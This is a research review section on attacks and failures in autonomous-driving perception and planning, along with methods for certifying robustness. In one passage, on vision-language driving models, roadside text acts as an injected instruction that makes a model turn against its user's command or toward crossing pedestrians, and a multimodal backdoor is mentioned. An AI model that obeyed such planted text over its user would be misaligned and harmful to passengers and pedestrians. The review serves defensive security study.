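A detector can also fail to detect an obstacle without a deliberate attack. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how flashing emergency lights affect the detection of cars. They started from 16 crashes in which Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged hit parked emergency vehicles.

Researchers recorded a car with emergency lights using the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3, and ran the footage through four public detectors. In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence in detecting the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. When the lights came on, it fluctuated and repeatedly fell below 0.4. One detector's confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on.

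The effect varied with the lights and was strongest in the dark. With one set of lights, a detector hardly lost the car, but with another its confidence fell below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. Feldman and colleagues also added three common trackers, but none compensated for the losses. This seems to contradict the stop-sign tests, in which tracking made up for many misses. One possible reason is that the detector's confidence rose and fell in time with the lights, so the misses could come in runs long enough for a tracker to drop the car. The measures also differed, since Feldman and colleagues recorded confidence and the stop-sign tests recorded whether a simulated car stopped.

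The researchers used only the cameras from the commercial systems and had no access to Tesla's own detectors. They acknowledge that their findings may not explain the crashes. Driver distraction had already emerged as a primary cause, and it is unclear why the cars' radar did not prevent the collisions. The US road safety agency told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

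The defence, Caracetamol, first uses a neural network to remove the flare from each frame. A copy of the detector, retrained on night-time pictures with artificial emergency lights, then examines the cleaned frame. The original detector still examines the original frame, so the system keeps everything it would have found before. Caracetamol then combines the two sets of detections.

The table shows average confidence on real videos of emergency vehicles, which the researchers took from YouTube.

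| Detector | Original | Retrained | Retrained, with flare removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Retraining, one of the defence's two parts, produced nearly all the improvement for Faster R-CNN, while YOLOv3 needed both parts. For YOLOv3, the share of detections with a confidence above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. The defence would therefore help a car that accepts YOLOv3 detections at a confidence of 0.5, but could hurt one that requires 0.8.

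All the published measures concern confidence and none counts false alarms, so a detector that became more confident about everything, including cars that were not there, would also score well. Flare removal and one detector together processed between 27 and 50 frames per second, but the full design also runs the original detector on every frame, so its speed remains an open question.

Feldman and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use emergency lights to disrupt driver assistance. They argue that the defence Caracetamol would resist such attackers because nobody can add an adversarial perturbation to the lights. That argument does not cover an attacker who alters something else in the scene, and the researchers did not test the defence against that.

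### An obstacle that is not there

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that simply injecting false LiDAR signals never produced an obstacle in Apollo's perception software. The false signals contained far fewer points than a real vehicle reflects, so the detector did not accept them as an object. Attackers therefore had to fool the learned detector as well as the sensor. By the following year, according to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), researchers had made a vehicle in Apollo's simulator brake hard for another vehicle that did not exist.

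Sato and colleagues produced the same kind of error on a physical vehicle. They created a false wall ahead of a vehicle that Autoware was driving at 15 km/h, and it stopped for as long as the attack lasted. They could still place about a thousand false points in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h, at its braking distance, but no self-driving software was in control, so the test did not show how a self-driving vehicle would react.

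These attacks need an older type of LiDAR that scans in a predictable pattern. Many newer sensors vary their timing, which defeats the attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also note that it remains difficult to create a false object within 5 metres of a car that has a modern sensor and a robust detector. But the planner may still brake for a more distant false object if the tracker accepts it and the prediction software predicts that it will soon move into the car's path. The software stages that compensate for brief missed detections can therefore also prolong a false alarm.

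For cameras, *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) used a driving simulator to test an illusion that four public detectors mistook for a real object. It fooled the detectors in more than 90% of frames under the best conditions and in 60–80% under poorer ones, but only when the car was within about 10 metres. Shuvo and Hossain argue from the distances and speeds that a car would then have too little time to do anything but brake hard. They also simulated the effect on a network of connected cars, where false emergency messages delayed safety updates by 68–89%.

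A false obstacle makes "car in front" true when no car is there, so under the driving rule the car usually stops. A sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision, and a car that never moves again blocks the road, even though stopping seems safer than missing a real obstacle. Planners can also stop needlessly for real obstacles because of a fault in the rules rather than in perception.

### A wrong lane or position

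A car can misjudge its position even if it recognises every object correctly. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack on automated lane centring, the driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Changes to the appearance of the road surface shifted the detected lane to the left, and the steering followed. Lane centring feeds a continuous measurement into the steering instead of a true-or-false predicate, so no symbol visibly flips, but small errors in every frame can add up to a large error in the car's position.

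Many vehicles locate themselves by comparing LiDAR measurements with a stored map or with earlier measurements. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing attack on the positioning system of a LiDAR-equipped robot during long-distance travel. It also introduces a score that estimates how vulnerable this matching process is to spoofing, which designers could use to compare systems. The attack was not demonstrated on a road car, and cars often combine LiDAR with satellite positioning and motion sensors.

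Symbolic rules also depend on the car's position. A map can be used to check whether the detector has missed a traffic light, but only if the car has correctly identified the junction it is approaching.

### Text that becomes an instruction

Some newer driving systems replace the separate steps with a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and text and chooses an action. Their ability to read signs exposes these models to a different attack, in which text in the scene can act as an instruction to the model instead of as information about the road.

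*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports tests on edited pictures of real streets. In one, the model turned right because it followed the wording of a roadside advertisement, although the user had told it to drive ahead. In another, the same kind of model ignored a genuine road-closed sign. Ignoring all text would prevent the first error but make the second more common. The paper's defence compares the text with the rest of the picture. In a drone test, people were visible on a rooftop, so the defence rejected a false assurance that it was safe to land there.

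In an experiment from *CHAI* (2025), a model decided to brake because of pedestrians and other vehicles. After an attacker's sign appeared in the picture, the sign's text caused the model to turn left instead, although pedestrians were crossing there. The model still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals, so its symbols were largely correct.

A controller with explicit rules would be harder to redirect in this way. If its rule is to brake for pedestrians and it has detected pedestrians, no wording on a sign can override that rule unless an engineer has written an exception for it. An attacker would have to make a predicate false. More generally, *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly contrasts modular systems, which keep risks in separate compartments, with vision-language models, which process sensor data and control together. In the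 Autoware test, however, the false report still passed from the detector to the planner, even though they were separate modules.

### Which of the tested systems use explicit rules?

Few of these experiments involve a complete neurosymbolic controller. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe a broader move towards end-to-end driving models, which turn images into actions without rule-based steps in between. Manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to show which design a car uses.

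| Study | What the experiment measured | Explicit symbolic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Whether a simulated car stopped | Yes, a list of tracked objects and a programmed planner |
| Sato and colleagues, Autoware vehicle | Whether a real vehicle stopped | Yes, a programmed planner, but no neural detector |
| Sato and colleagues, tests at 60 km/h | Detections and false points on a moving car | None in the test |
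| Wang, Xie and colleagues | The sign display in four commercial cars | Unknown |
| Feldman and colleagues | Public detectors on footage from commercial cameras | None in the test |
| Shuvo and Hossain | Public detectors in a driving simulator | None in the measured attack |
| *CHAI* and *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* | The decision of a vision-language model | No, the model chooses the action |

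The Autoware vehicle found objects by grouping nearby LiDAR points, a geometric method that uses no neural network. The test therefore shows that a false fact can redirect a programmed planner on a real vehicle, but not that an attacker can produce that fact by fooling a trained network. The simulated car comes closest to the definition of a neurosymbolic controller, because neural detectors supplied the error rates and a program chose the action. But the detectors were run on the signs in advance, and the simulator then edited the symbols to match the results. No study in the table follows an attack from a changed scene, through a neural detector and explicit rules, to the movement of a physical car.

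These experiments include no malicious attack on a public road. Sato and colleagues used a private road, Wang, Xie and colleagues used an empty rooftop car park, and Feldman and colleagues worked on university premises. The 16 Tesla crashes were accidents. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported in the United States between July 2021 and May 2024, but that total is not evidence that any of them was an attack. Investigators could also struggle to recognise an attack, because the car's log may look the same whether glare or an attacker hid the obstacle.

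## Can a rule-based planner be misled when perception is correct?

Even if a completely secure perception-to-symbol interface gave the planner only true symbols, a bad rule could still turn them into a bad action. An attacker could exploit such a rule without fooling a detector.

The main study of this problem is *Too Afraid to Drive*, which introduced the testing tool PlanFuzz in 2022. It examines behavioural planning, the software that decides whether a car should keep driving, stop, turn or change lanes. The researchers found that industry-grade systems at the time generally used handwritten programs for these decisions. Learned planners were still experimental. Many could not handle junctions or pedestrians, and engineers had trouble debugging them or making them obey safety rules.

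### When is a planner too cautious?

The researchers expected handwritten planners to err towards caution, because a single fatal crash can ruin a company's reputation or put it out of business. They call a decision overly conservative if it departs from normal driving and makes the trip fail or seriously delays it. For example, the car might brake hard, stop permanently, or give up a turn or lane change that its route requires.

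A semantic denial-of-service vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone cause such a decision. An ordinary denial-of-service attack makes a website unavailable, often by crashing or overloading it. In the driving version, the software keeps running normally but the car no longer provides a useful service. The attacker in the study has no access to the car and can only add ordinary objects or road users to the scene. Blocking the car's path doesn't count, since any sensible driver would stop.

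To find unjustified stops automatically, the researchers had to define when a stop is unjustified. They wrote rules called planning invariants, each of which names a driving situation, a set of conditions on nearby objects, and the decision that the planner should keep to. For following a lane, the invariant amounts to

every nearby object is harmless → the car does not stop.

A stationary object is harmless if it lies completely outside the lanes the car plans to use. A vehicle is harmless if it follows at a safe distance or stays in another lane, and a pedestrian is harmless if they are off the road and not heading towards it. The researchers based these conditions on common driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook.

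PlanFuzz searches for exceptions to the invariants. It adds random objects to a simulated drive, moves any that break the conditions until they satisfy them, and runs the planner. It measures how close the planner came to a decision such as stopping, keeps the most promising cases, varies them and tries again. The planner receives the true position and size of every object, so a detection error cannot explain the result.

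### Nine flaws in three planners

The tests covered eight driving situations and three planners: two versions of Apollo's and one of Autoware's. PlanFuzz found nine flaws.

| Driving task | Flaws | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 1 in Apollo, 2 in Autoware | Safety margins that are too wide | Two permanent stops, one emergency stop |
| Crossing a junction | 3 in Apollo | Wrong judgements about what pedestrians or parked bicycles will do | Three permanent stops |
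| Changing lanes or using the oncoming lane to pass | 3 in Apollo | Wrong judgements about other vehicles (2), a programming bug (1) | Two permanent stops, one abandoned lane change |

Eight of the flaws can keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. One of those seven normally causes an emergency stop and only possibly a permanent one. Both versions of Apollo had all seven Apollo flaws, and the researchers confirmed that the flaws in the newer version remained in its successor, Apollo 6.0.

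Apollo's lane-following planner starts with the full width of the lane and subtracts whatever part is covered by each nearby stationary object and a safety margin around it. If the remaining space is narrower than the car, the planner marks the lane as blocked. The margin is a reasonable precaution, but it is the same wherever the object is, so objects completely outside a narrow lane can still make the planner treat the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car then stops and never continues. Autoware's program works differently but has a similar flaw, with an even wider margin.

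At a four-way stop, the Apollo driving program lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before the car and waits for them to leave. It can mistake a bicycle parked off the road for one waiting its turn, in which case the car stays stopped because the bicycle never leaves.

In both examples, the detector outputs true symbols, for an object beside the lane in the first and a stationary bicycle near the junction in the second. The planner's own rules then produce the false statements "lane blocked" and "bicycle waiting its turn".

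The researchers tested three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software, including perception. In the Autoware test, the car stopped on a clear road and had not moved after about 30 minutes, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it never would. They also recorded sensor data from a real car driven by a human. In every frame, Autoware detected the roadside objects correctly and its planner decided to stop. The flaw therefore does not depend on simulated sensor data, although the planner was not controlling the car.

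The researchers report no false positives, but that result depends on their definition of a harmless object. Few people would defend stopping forever for rubbish beside the road. A pedestrian standing beside a crossing is a harder case. A careful driver might reasonably wait briefly, so the clearer fault is that the planner never stops waiting.

### What did access to the code contribute?

Because the planners were ordinary programs, the researchers could trace each bad decision to particular lines of code. One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from deliberate caution, three from safety margins and five from the way the planner judged other road users' intentions.

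The planner's code was more important for explaining the flaws than for finding them. PlanFuzz normally uses the code to guide its search and finds a flaw in 46 seconds on average. With random search instead, the average rose to 208 seconds, mostly because of one flaw, but the tool still found all nine. The random search still used the code to recognise when the planner had made a bad decision. A general-purpose testing tool, with neither the guidance nor the rules about harmless objects, found none in 24 hours. All these tests began from situations in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so finding the flaws from scratch would take longer.

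A patch could fix the programming mistake. The code shows which margin causes the needless stop, but a smaller margin might let the car pass too close to a real obstacle, so finding a safe replacement requires evidence about driving. The researchers suggest varying the margin with speed, since a slower car needs less room, and detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects. They left both ideas to future work.

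PlanFuzz also cannot prove that a planner has no further flaws. It finds individual examples of a bad decision but does not identify all the conditions that would cause it.

### Later tests of Apollo and Autoware

More recent studies have found other planning faults in the same two systems. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo 7.0 in a simulator with one other vehicle on the road. In 20,635 tests, they found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which they traced to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. Five of the causes, which accounted for 156 cases, always left the car stuck.

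One of them again involved a stop sign. Apollo makes a car stop by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the part of the program that handles stop signs can remove the wall. In some tests, the car planned a new route just after its front had crossed the stop line. The program then treated the situation as ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed and the car never moved again. The stop sign was real and each rule made sense on its own, but the combination of rules trapped the car.

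Another fault made the planner brake too slowly. The part that smooths the ride prevented full braking, and the car hit a stopped vehicle that it had detected about 20 metres ahead. Full braking should have stopped the car in about 6.5 metres. Perception also contributed, because the car had not detected the vehicle reliably from further away. Unlike PlanFuzz, these tests ran the whole driving system, so they do not isolate the planner completely.

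Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared with no apparent side effects. Most of the others would be harder to fix. Changing how the planner optimises its path could cause failures elsewhere, and some situations require functions that Apollo does not have. For example, its documentation describes a way to escape after a long wait behind a stopped vehicle, but the program does not include it.

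*Decictor* (2024) looked for less severe errors. It changed the behaviour of other road users in ways that should not have affected Apollo's best path, and found an average of about 64 cases in which Apollo chose a worse one. *Txt2Sce* (2025) reports that an Autoware car failed to start because two parts of its planner used mismatched path identifiers, a cause confirmed in the source code. Neither study involved an attacker, but both support the view that accurate information about the scene does not guarantee a sensible plan.

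### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), people posted videos of Waymo robotaxis stopped at unlit traffic lights, some in the middle of a junction.

Waymo programs its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, the usual rule for human drivers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit lights on the day of a power cut. But a car sometimes requests confirmation that it should proceed, and waits for a remote worker to reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. During the power cut, so many cars requested confirmation that requests backed up, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

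Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first few hours passed without notable problems, but requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these cases, the car later drove on by itself; in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand.

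Some of these stops happened away from unlit traffic lights, because of ordinary traffic or other drivers' behaviour, so the figures are not a failure rate for the junctions.

Waymo says the cars recognised the unlit lights in the vast majority of situations and that the four-way-stop rule was correct. It attributes the delays to the cars' cautious practice of waiting for confirmation, combined with slow responses from remote assistance. Waymo has an interest in how the public and the regulator see the event, and it does not reveal whether a handwritten rule or a learned model decides when a car should ask for help.

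The event also exposed a weakness that tests of a single car would miss. The people who answer requests for confirmation can easily handle one, but hundreds of cars facing the same problem can overwhelm them. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

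### Robotaxis and traffic cones

In 2021, a Waymo taxi in Arizona stopped at a lane closed with cones and blocked the road. It drove away when roadside assistance arrived, then stopped again at more cones. *Too Afraid to Drive* cites a passenger's video of the ride as evidence of a possible planning flaw, because the car's display showed the surrounding objects correctly.

Waymo gave a different explanation. According to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*, the company said that the car had detected an unusual situation and asked for remote guidance, but that its specialists had given incorrect guidance. In such exchanges, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car might ask which lane a set of cones is meant to close, and the remote worker can see the car's camera images and a model of what it has detected.

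The two explanations are compatible. The planner may have been unable to handle correctly detected cones, and the remote advice may then have made matters worse. The company has confirmed only that the advice was faulty.

In 2023, activists protesting against driverless cars in San Francisco used traffic cones to immobilise robotaxis operated by Waymo and Cruise. Connecticut Public (2023) carried a radio report that the cones confused the cars' sensors. But a car would also stay still if it detected the cone correctly and its rules prohibited it from moving, so the stops alone do not show whether perception or planning was responsible.

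### How many planners still use rules?

Handwritten planning remains central to the open-source systems in these studies. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) describes how Apollo and Autoware choose between predefined driving scenarios and apply traffic rules in separate parts of the program. Autoware's learned planner is still optional.

Commercial systems have moved further towards learning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end network, and disputes the common belief that Waymo relies mainly on handwritten rules. Tsui's slides in *ML at Waymo* (2026) list driving actions among the outputs of Waymo's main AI model.

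However, Waymo does not leave every decision to a single network. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI alone is not enough and that relying on one end-to-end system adds risk. In *Waymo AI*, a personal summary of a company post, bengravell describes a separate safety check on the learned driver's output and presumes that the check is not learned, but Waymo's public descriptions leave the balance between rules and learning unclear.

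Today's robotaxis therefore may not have the nine PlanFuzz flaws. But a learned planner can also be too cautious, and its engineers would have no single line of code to inspect. If a company keeps explicit rules as a final safety check, an overly strict rule could still stop a car whose detector and learned planner were both right.

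## What can be proved about the detector and the rules together?

PlanFuzz finds bad planning decisions but cannot show that none remain, and attacks on detectors have the same limitation. If ten attacks fail against a red-light detector, an eleventh may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that the output stays the same for every input change within a stated limit, such as "no pixel changes by more than 0.001". It covers every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

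A certificate proves that a system's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A detector that never reports a red light is stable but useless. Chen and Zhao produced a similar case when they tested their attribute-based classifier on sums of five handwritten digits. The classifier tolerates a set number of misread digits. When they raised that number to five, no attack could change its answer, but the answer also no longer depended on the picture, and only 29.9% of the sums were right. Many studies therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the system's answer is correct and provably stays correct under the attacks considered.

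### Pushing ranges through the network and the rules

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with a range. If a pixel has the value 0.40 and the attacker can change it by up to 0.01, its range is 0.39 to 0.41. The method then works out the lowest and highest output of every unit in the network, layer by layer. For a unit that computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the lowest output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the highest is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. The last layer gives a range for each symbol.

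Manginas and colleagues continue this calculation through the rules. Their score for the driving rules is (1 − car) × (1 − red) × accelerate + brake, and it has to stay above 0.5. Suppose that on a clear road the ranges are 0 to 0.1 for "red", 0 to 0.2 for "car", 0.6 to 0.8 for "accelerate" and 0.2 to 0.4 for "brake". (These ranges are invented.) The lowest possible score is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.632,

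so no allowed change can make the car break the rules, and the frame gets a certificate.

If the ranges widen to 0.4–0.8 for "accelerate" and 0.2–0.6 for "brake", the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.488, and the proof fails. But this calculation uses the lowest value for both actions, which is impossible because the two values always sum to 1. With that constraint, the score cannot fall below 0.776. The frame is safe even though the method cannot prove it, so failing to certify a case does not show that it is unsafe.

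When a rule uses a cut-off, the range of possible values can include both sides of it, so a proof has to follow both branches of the rule. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, give a small example. A program receives a number x between −5 and 5, and a network turns it into a number y between −2 and 2. If y is at most 1, the program sets z to x + 10. Otherwise, it sets z to x − 5. The program is safe if z never exceeds 1. Since y can fall on either side of 1, both branches are possible. The first gives a z between 5 and 15, which is unsafe, and the second gives a z between −10 and 0, which is safe. Similarly, if the value for "red light" can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, a proof about a rule with a cut-off of 0.5 has to cover both braking and driving on.

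Yang and Chaudhuri use these branches to train the network. They weight each branch by the share of the range that leads into it, here 75% for the unsafe branch and 25% for the safe one. Training then makes the unsafe branch less dangerous or less likely. A program that does well in training still needs a separate proof, because the method samples branches instead of checking them all and can overlook an unsafe branch with a very small share.

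### Why exact bounds are out of reach

To join the rules to the networks, Manginas and colleagues convert the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. "And" becomes multiplication, "or" becomes addition, and "not" becomes subtraction from 1. The conversion arranges the rules so that this arithmetic gives the correct probability. The networks and the circuit then form one calculation, which existing verification software can process almost as if it were a single network.

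The exact lowest score would be better than an estimate, but finding it can take a lot of computation. In these circuits, the lowest and highest scores always occur when every symbol is at one end of its range, so with n symbols there are 2ⁿ combinations to check in the worst case. The driving rules have only four inputs, which gives 16 combinations. Adding five handwritten digits requires ten probabilities per digit, or 50 in all, which gives about 10¹⁵ combinations.

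Evaluating a single combination can also be hard if the rules have not been converted into a circuit, because the computer has to add up the probabilities of every situation the rules allow. Conversion does this work once, at the start. The worst combination still has to be found, and Manginas and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

The approximate method finished every experiment. A hybrid that uses ranges for the network and an exact solver for the rules did not finish any case with five or six digits within 72 hours when pixels could change by up to 0.01. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, took an average of 314 seconds per picture to check the digit reader without any rules.

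### What the method certified

The next table gives the share of sums that each method certified for a pixel change of up to 0.001.

| Digits in the sum | Approximate method | Exact solver for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 78.3% |

The approximation lowers the certified share by almost nothing with two digits and by 1.6 percentage points with five. Most of the decline occurs because longer sums contain more digits, and one insecure digit is enough to prevent a sum from being certified. If each digit independently had a 95.2% chance of staying secure, the certified shares for two to five digits would be 90.6%, 86.3%, 82.1% and 78.2%, which nearly match the right-hand column.

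For the driving test, Manginas and colleagues took 3,143 frames from 22 dashcam videos. They kept only frames that fit the rules, in which the car was either moving with no red light or stopped car ahead, or standing still with at least one of them ahead. This rules out a frame in which the car waits for a pedestrian on an otherwise clear road. They trained two networks on 80% of the frames, one to detect the two hazards and one to choose between accelerating and braking. On the remaining frames, the networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. They split the data by frame and not by video, so similar frames from one drive could appear in both the training and test sets.

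The certificates cover the remaining 20%, about 630 frames. The paper does not give its pixel scale, so the middle column is based on an assumed scale of 0 to 1, which is common. On that scale, a camera's 256 grey levels are about 0.004 apart.

| Largest pixel change | In grey levels | Certified frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.6% |
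| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0% |

A change of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, eliminated every certificate. The networks might still withstand such a change. Manginas and colleagues did not attack them, so the true share of secure frames at that size could be anything from none to nearly all.

The method had certified about 90% of two-digit sums at the same limit. The rules for driving are simpler than those for addition, so the networks must account for the difference. A driving frame contains 230,400 colour values. Each can widen the ranges a little, and the widening accumulates over six layers.

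Neither driving network was trained to make certification easier. Manginas and colleagues expect such training to increase the limits substantially, and also suggest ways to calculate tighter ranges. Each frame took about 0.09 seconds on their server, so speed is not the obstacle.

### Consistent is not the same as true

A driving certificate proves that the score stays above 0.5, so the perceived scene and the chosen action remain consistent with the rules. It does not prove that the symbols stay the same. Suppose the action network keeps "brake" at 0.7 or higher under every allowed change. The score then cannot fall below 0.7, so the frame is certified even if an attacker can lower "red light", its most important symbol, from 0.95 to 0.05.

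In this design the car still brakes, because the second network, not the symbols, determines the action. In a controller whose rules choose the action, the same false symbol would send the car through the light. Such a controller needs a certificate for "red light" itself, or at least for the probability that there is some reason to brake. The detector's ranges would provide one, but the published results cover only the combined score.

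When the detector reads the unaltered image correctly, the certificate gives some protection. If "red light" is 0.95 without an attack, its range includes 0.95, so the first part of the score adds at most 0.05 to the lower bound. "Brake" must then stay above 0.45 for the frame to pass, so the certificate nearly proves that the car keeps braking.

That protection disappears if the detector misses the light in the original image. Both networks receive the same picture, so glare can lead one to output "no red light" and the other to output "accelerate". These outputs agree, so the frame can get a certificate. The proof then shows that small changes to the image will not correct the mistake.

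### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing treats the system as a black box. It makes many copies of the input image, adds random noise to each, runs the system on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image hardly changes the noisy copies as a group, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, use the standard formula for the largest change that cannot alter the result:

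R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The radius R is the limit, σ is the strength of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and a detector answers "red light" on 90% of the noisy copies and "no red light" on 10%, the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64. If the detector answered "red light" on 99% of the copies, the radius would be 1.16.

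This radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, so an attacker can spread the change thinly or concentrate it on a few pixels. Stronger noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that, with ordinary smoothing on animal photographs, accuracy without an attack fell from 84.0% at a σ of 0.25 to 59.6% at a σ of 1.

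Smoothing has two practical drawbacks. First, the vote shares are estimates, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty, and a good estimate needs many copies. Zhang, Li and colleagues used 10,000 per picture. Second, the certificate applies only to the voting system, so a car that ran its detector once per frame would have no such guarantee. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) says more generally that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

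### A vote over flipped concepts

The same idea works for concepts that are either present or absent. The method flips each concept at random with a fixed probability ρ, instead of adding noise to pixels, and takes a vote over the results. It then calculates how many concepts an attacker could flip without changing the winner of the vote.

Take a flip probability of 20% and a winner with 95% of the votes, and suppose an attacker flips one concept. Before the attack, that concept had its original value in 80% of the copies and the opposite value in 20%. The attack exchanges those shares. In the worst case, all the lost votes came from the 20% with the opposite value, where the winner therefore won only 15 out of every 20. After the attack, this group makes up 80% of the copies, and the winner's share is

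0.8 × 15/20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

The winner keeps its majority, so one flip cannot change the result. Against two flips, its guaranteed share drops to 35%, so the certificate fails. With a flip probability of 20% and only two possible answers, the winner needs more than 87.5% of the votes to be certified against one flip and nearly 97% against two.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues calculated such certificates in 2026 for bottleneck models and ordinary classifiers. With the same flip probability, the average certificate for ten classes of everyday objects covered about three flips out of 18 concepts. For 200 bird species, the average was 0.009 flips for the ordinary classifier and 0.002 for the bottleneck model, so fewer than one bird picture in a hundred had a certificate against even a single flip. The bottleneck model had no consistent advantage on either task.

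As in their other tests, the flips changed the picture itself, so the certificates do not cover a detector that misreads an unchanged bird.

Applying the vote to a detector's symbols would not protect the controller when a single symbol determines the correct action. On an empty road, for example, the driving rule has to react when "red light" alone becomes true. A controller certified against one flipped symbol would give the same answer for "red light" and "no red light", so it would be wrong in one of the two cases. No certificate of this kind can protect such a pivotal predicate, so the proof has to show that the attacker cannot flip the symbol, which requires a limit on changes to the image.

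### How errors pass through the rules

For some systems, a proof about the detectors also gives a proof about the whole system. In Chen and Zhao's road-sign classifier, the answer can change by no more than the attributes do in total, so limits on the attributes add up to a limit on the answer. If a certificate showed that at most 0.05 of the probability could move between colours, 0.02 between shapes and 0.03 between the markings on the sign, at most 0.10 could move between signs. A lead of 0.7 to 0.2 would shrink to 0.6 to 0.3 at worst, so the answer would stay the same. Chen and Zhao tested the system with attacks but did not calculate certificates for their attribute detectors.

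Tests of a correction for misread attributes show why a bound on each attribute is necessary. The correction works when the attacker disturbs only a few attributes. In sums of five digits, it kept accuracy above 80% under an attack that reduced the uncorrected version to below 40%. On road signs, it made almost no difference. All the diamond-shaped signs in the data were white, so a network could learn to use the shape as evidence for the colour. An attack on one attribute then caused errors in the others as well, and the correction for those signs covers only one error. A proof that assumes only one attribute can be wrong would not have covered this attack. Adversarial training reduced the spread of errors to other attributes.

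Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, carry certificates through rules that can correct a detector. Their example is a speed-limit sign that an attacker has altered so that the main classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9. A separate detector correctly finds no octagon. The rule "a stop sign is an octagon" has a weight w, and the corrected probability is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × eʷ).

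Kang and colleagues used a weight of 1.5 in their experiments, which gives a result of about 0.67. The rule reduces the error, but a controller with a cut-off of 0.5 would still accept the stop sign. The controller would reject it only if the weight were above 2.2.

To get a certificate, Kang and colleagues first use smoothing to find a range for each detector's reading. They prove a formula that converts those ranges into a range for the corrected probability. In the same example, if an allowed change could raise the octagon reading to 0.2, the corrected probability of a stop sign could rise to about 0.77. The formula is quick to calculate because the rules are again expressed as a circuit. Kang and colleagues say that KEMLP, the earlier sign classifier with supporting detectors, used a type of logic network whose computation grows exponentially with the number of detectors.

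The system built by Kang and colleagues outputs a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, 90% in the experiments. This technique, called conformal prediction, measures how poorly the right answers fit on a separate collection of examples, uses those measurements to set a threshold, and includes every answer that fits well enough to meet it. An attack normally breaks the guarantee because the attacked picture is unlike those examples. Kang and colleagues restore the guarantee by assuming the worst allowed change when they set the threshold.

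Their certified frequency on road signs, animals and everyday objects was consistently higher than that of an earlier method that used smoothing without rules, with a large gap at 0.5, the highest radius tested. A controller could respond to a set such as "stop sign or speed limit" by choosing the more cautious action. But the 90% is an average over all pictures, so the right sign can still be missing from one set in ten.

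### Does knowledge make the certificates stronger?

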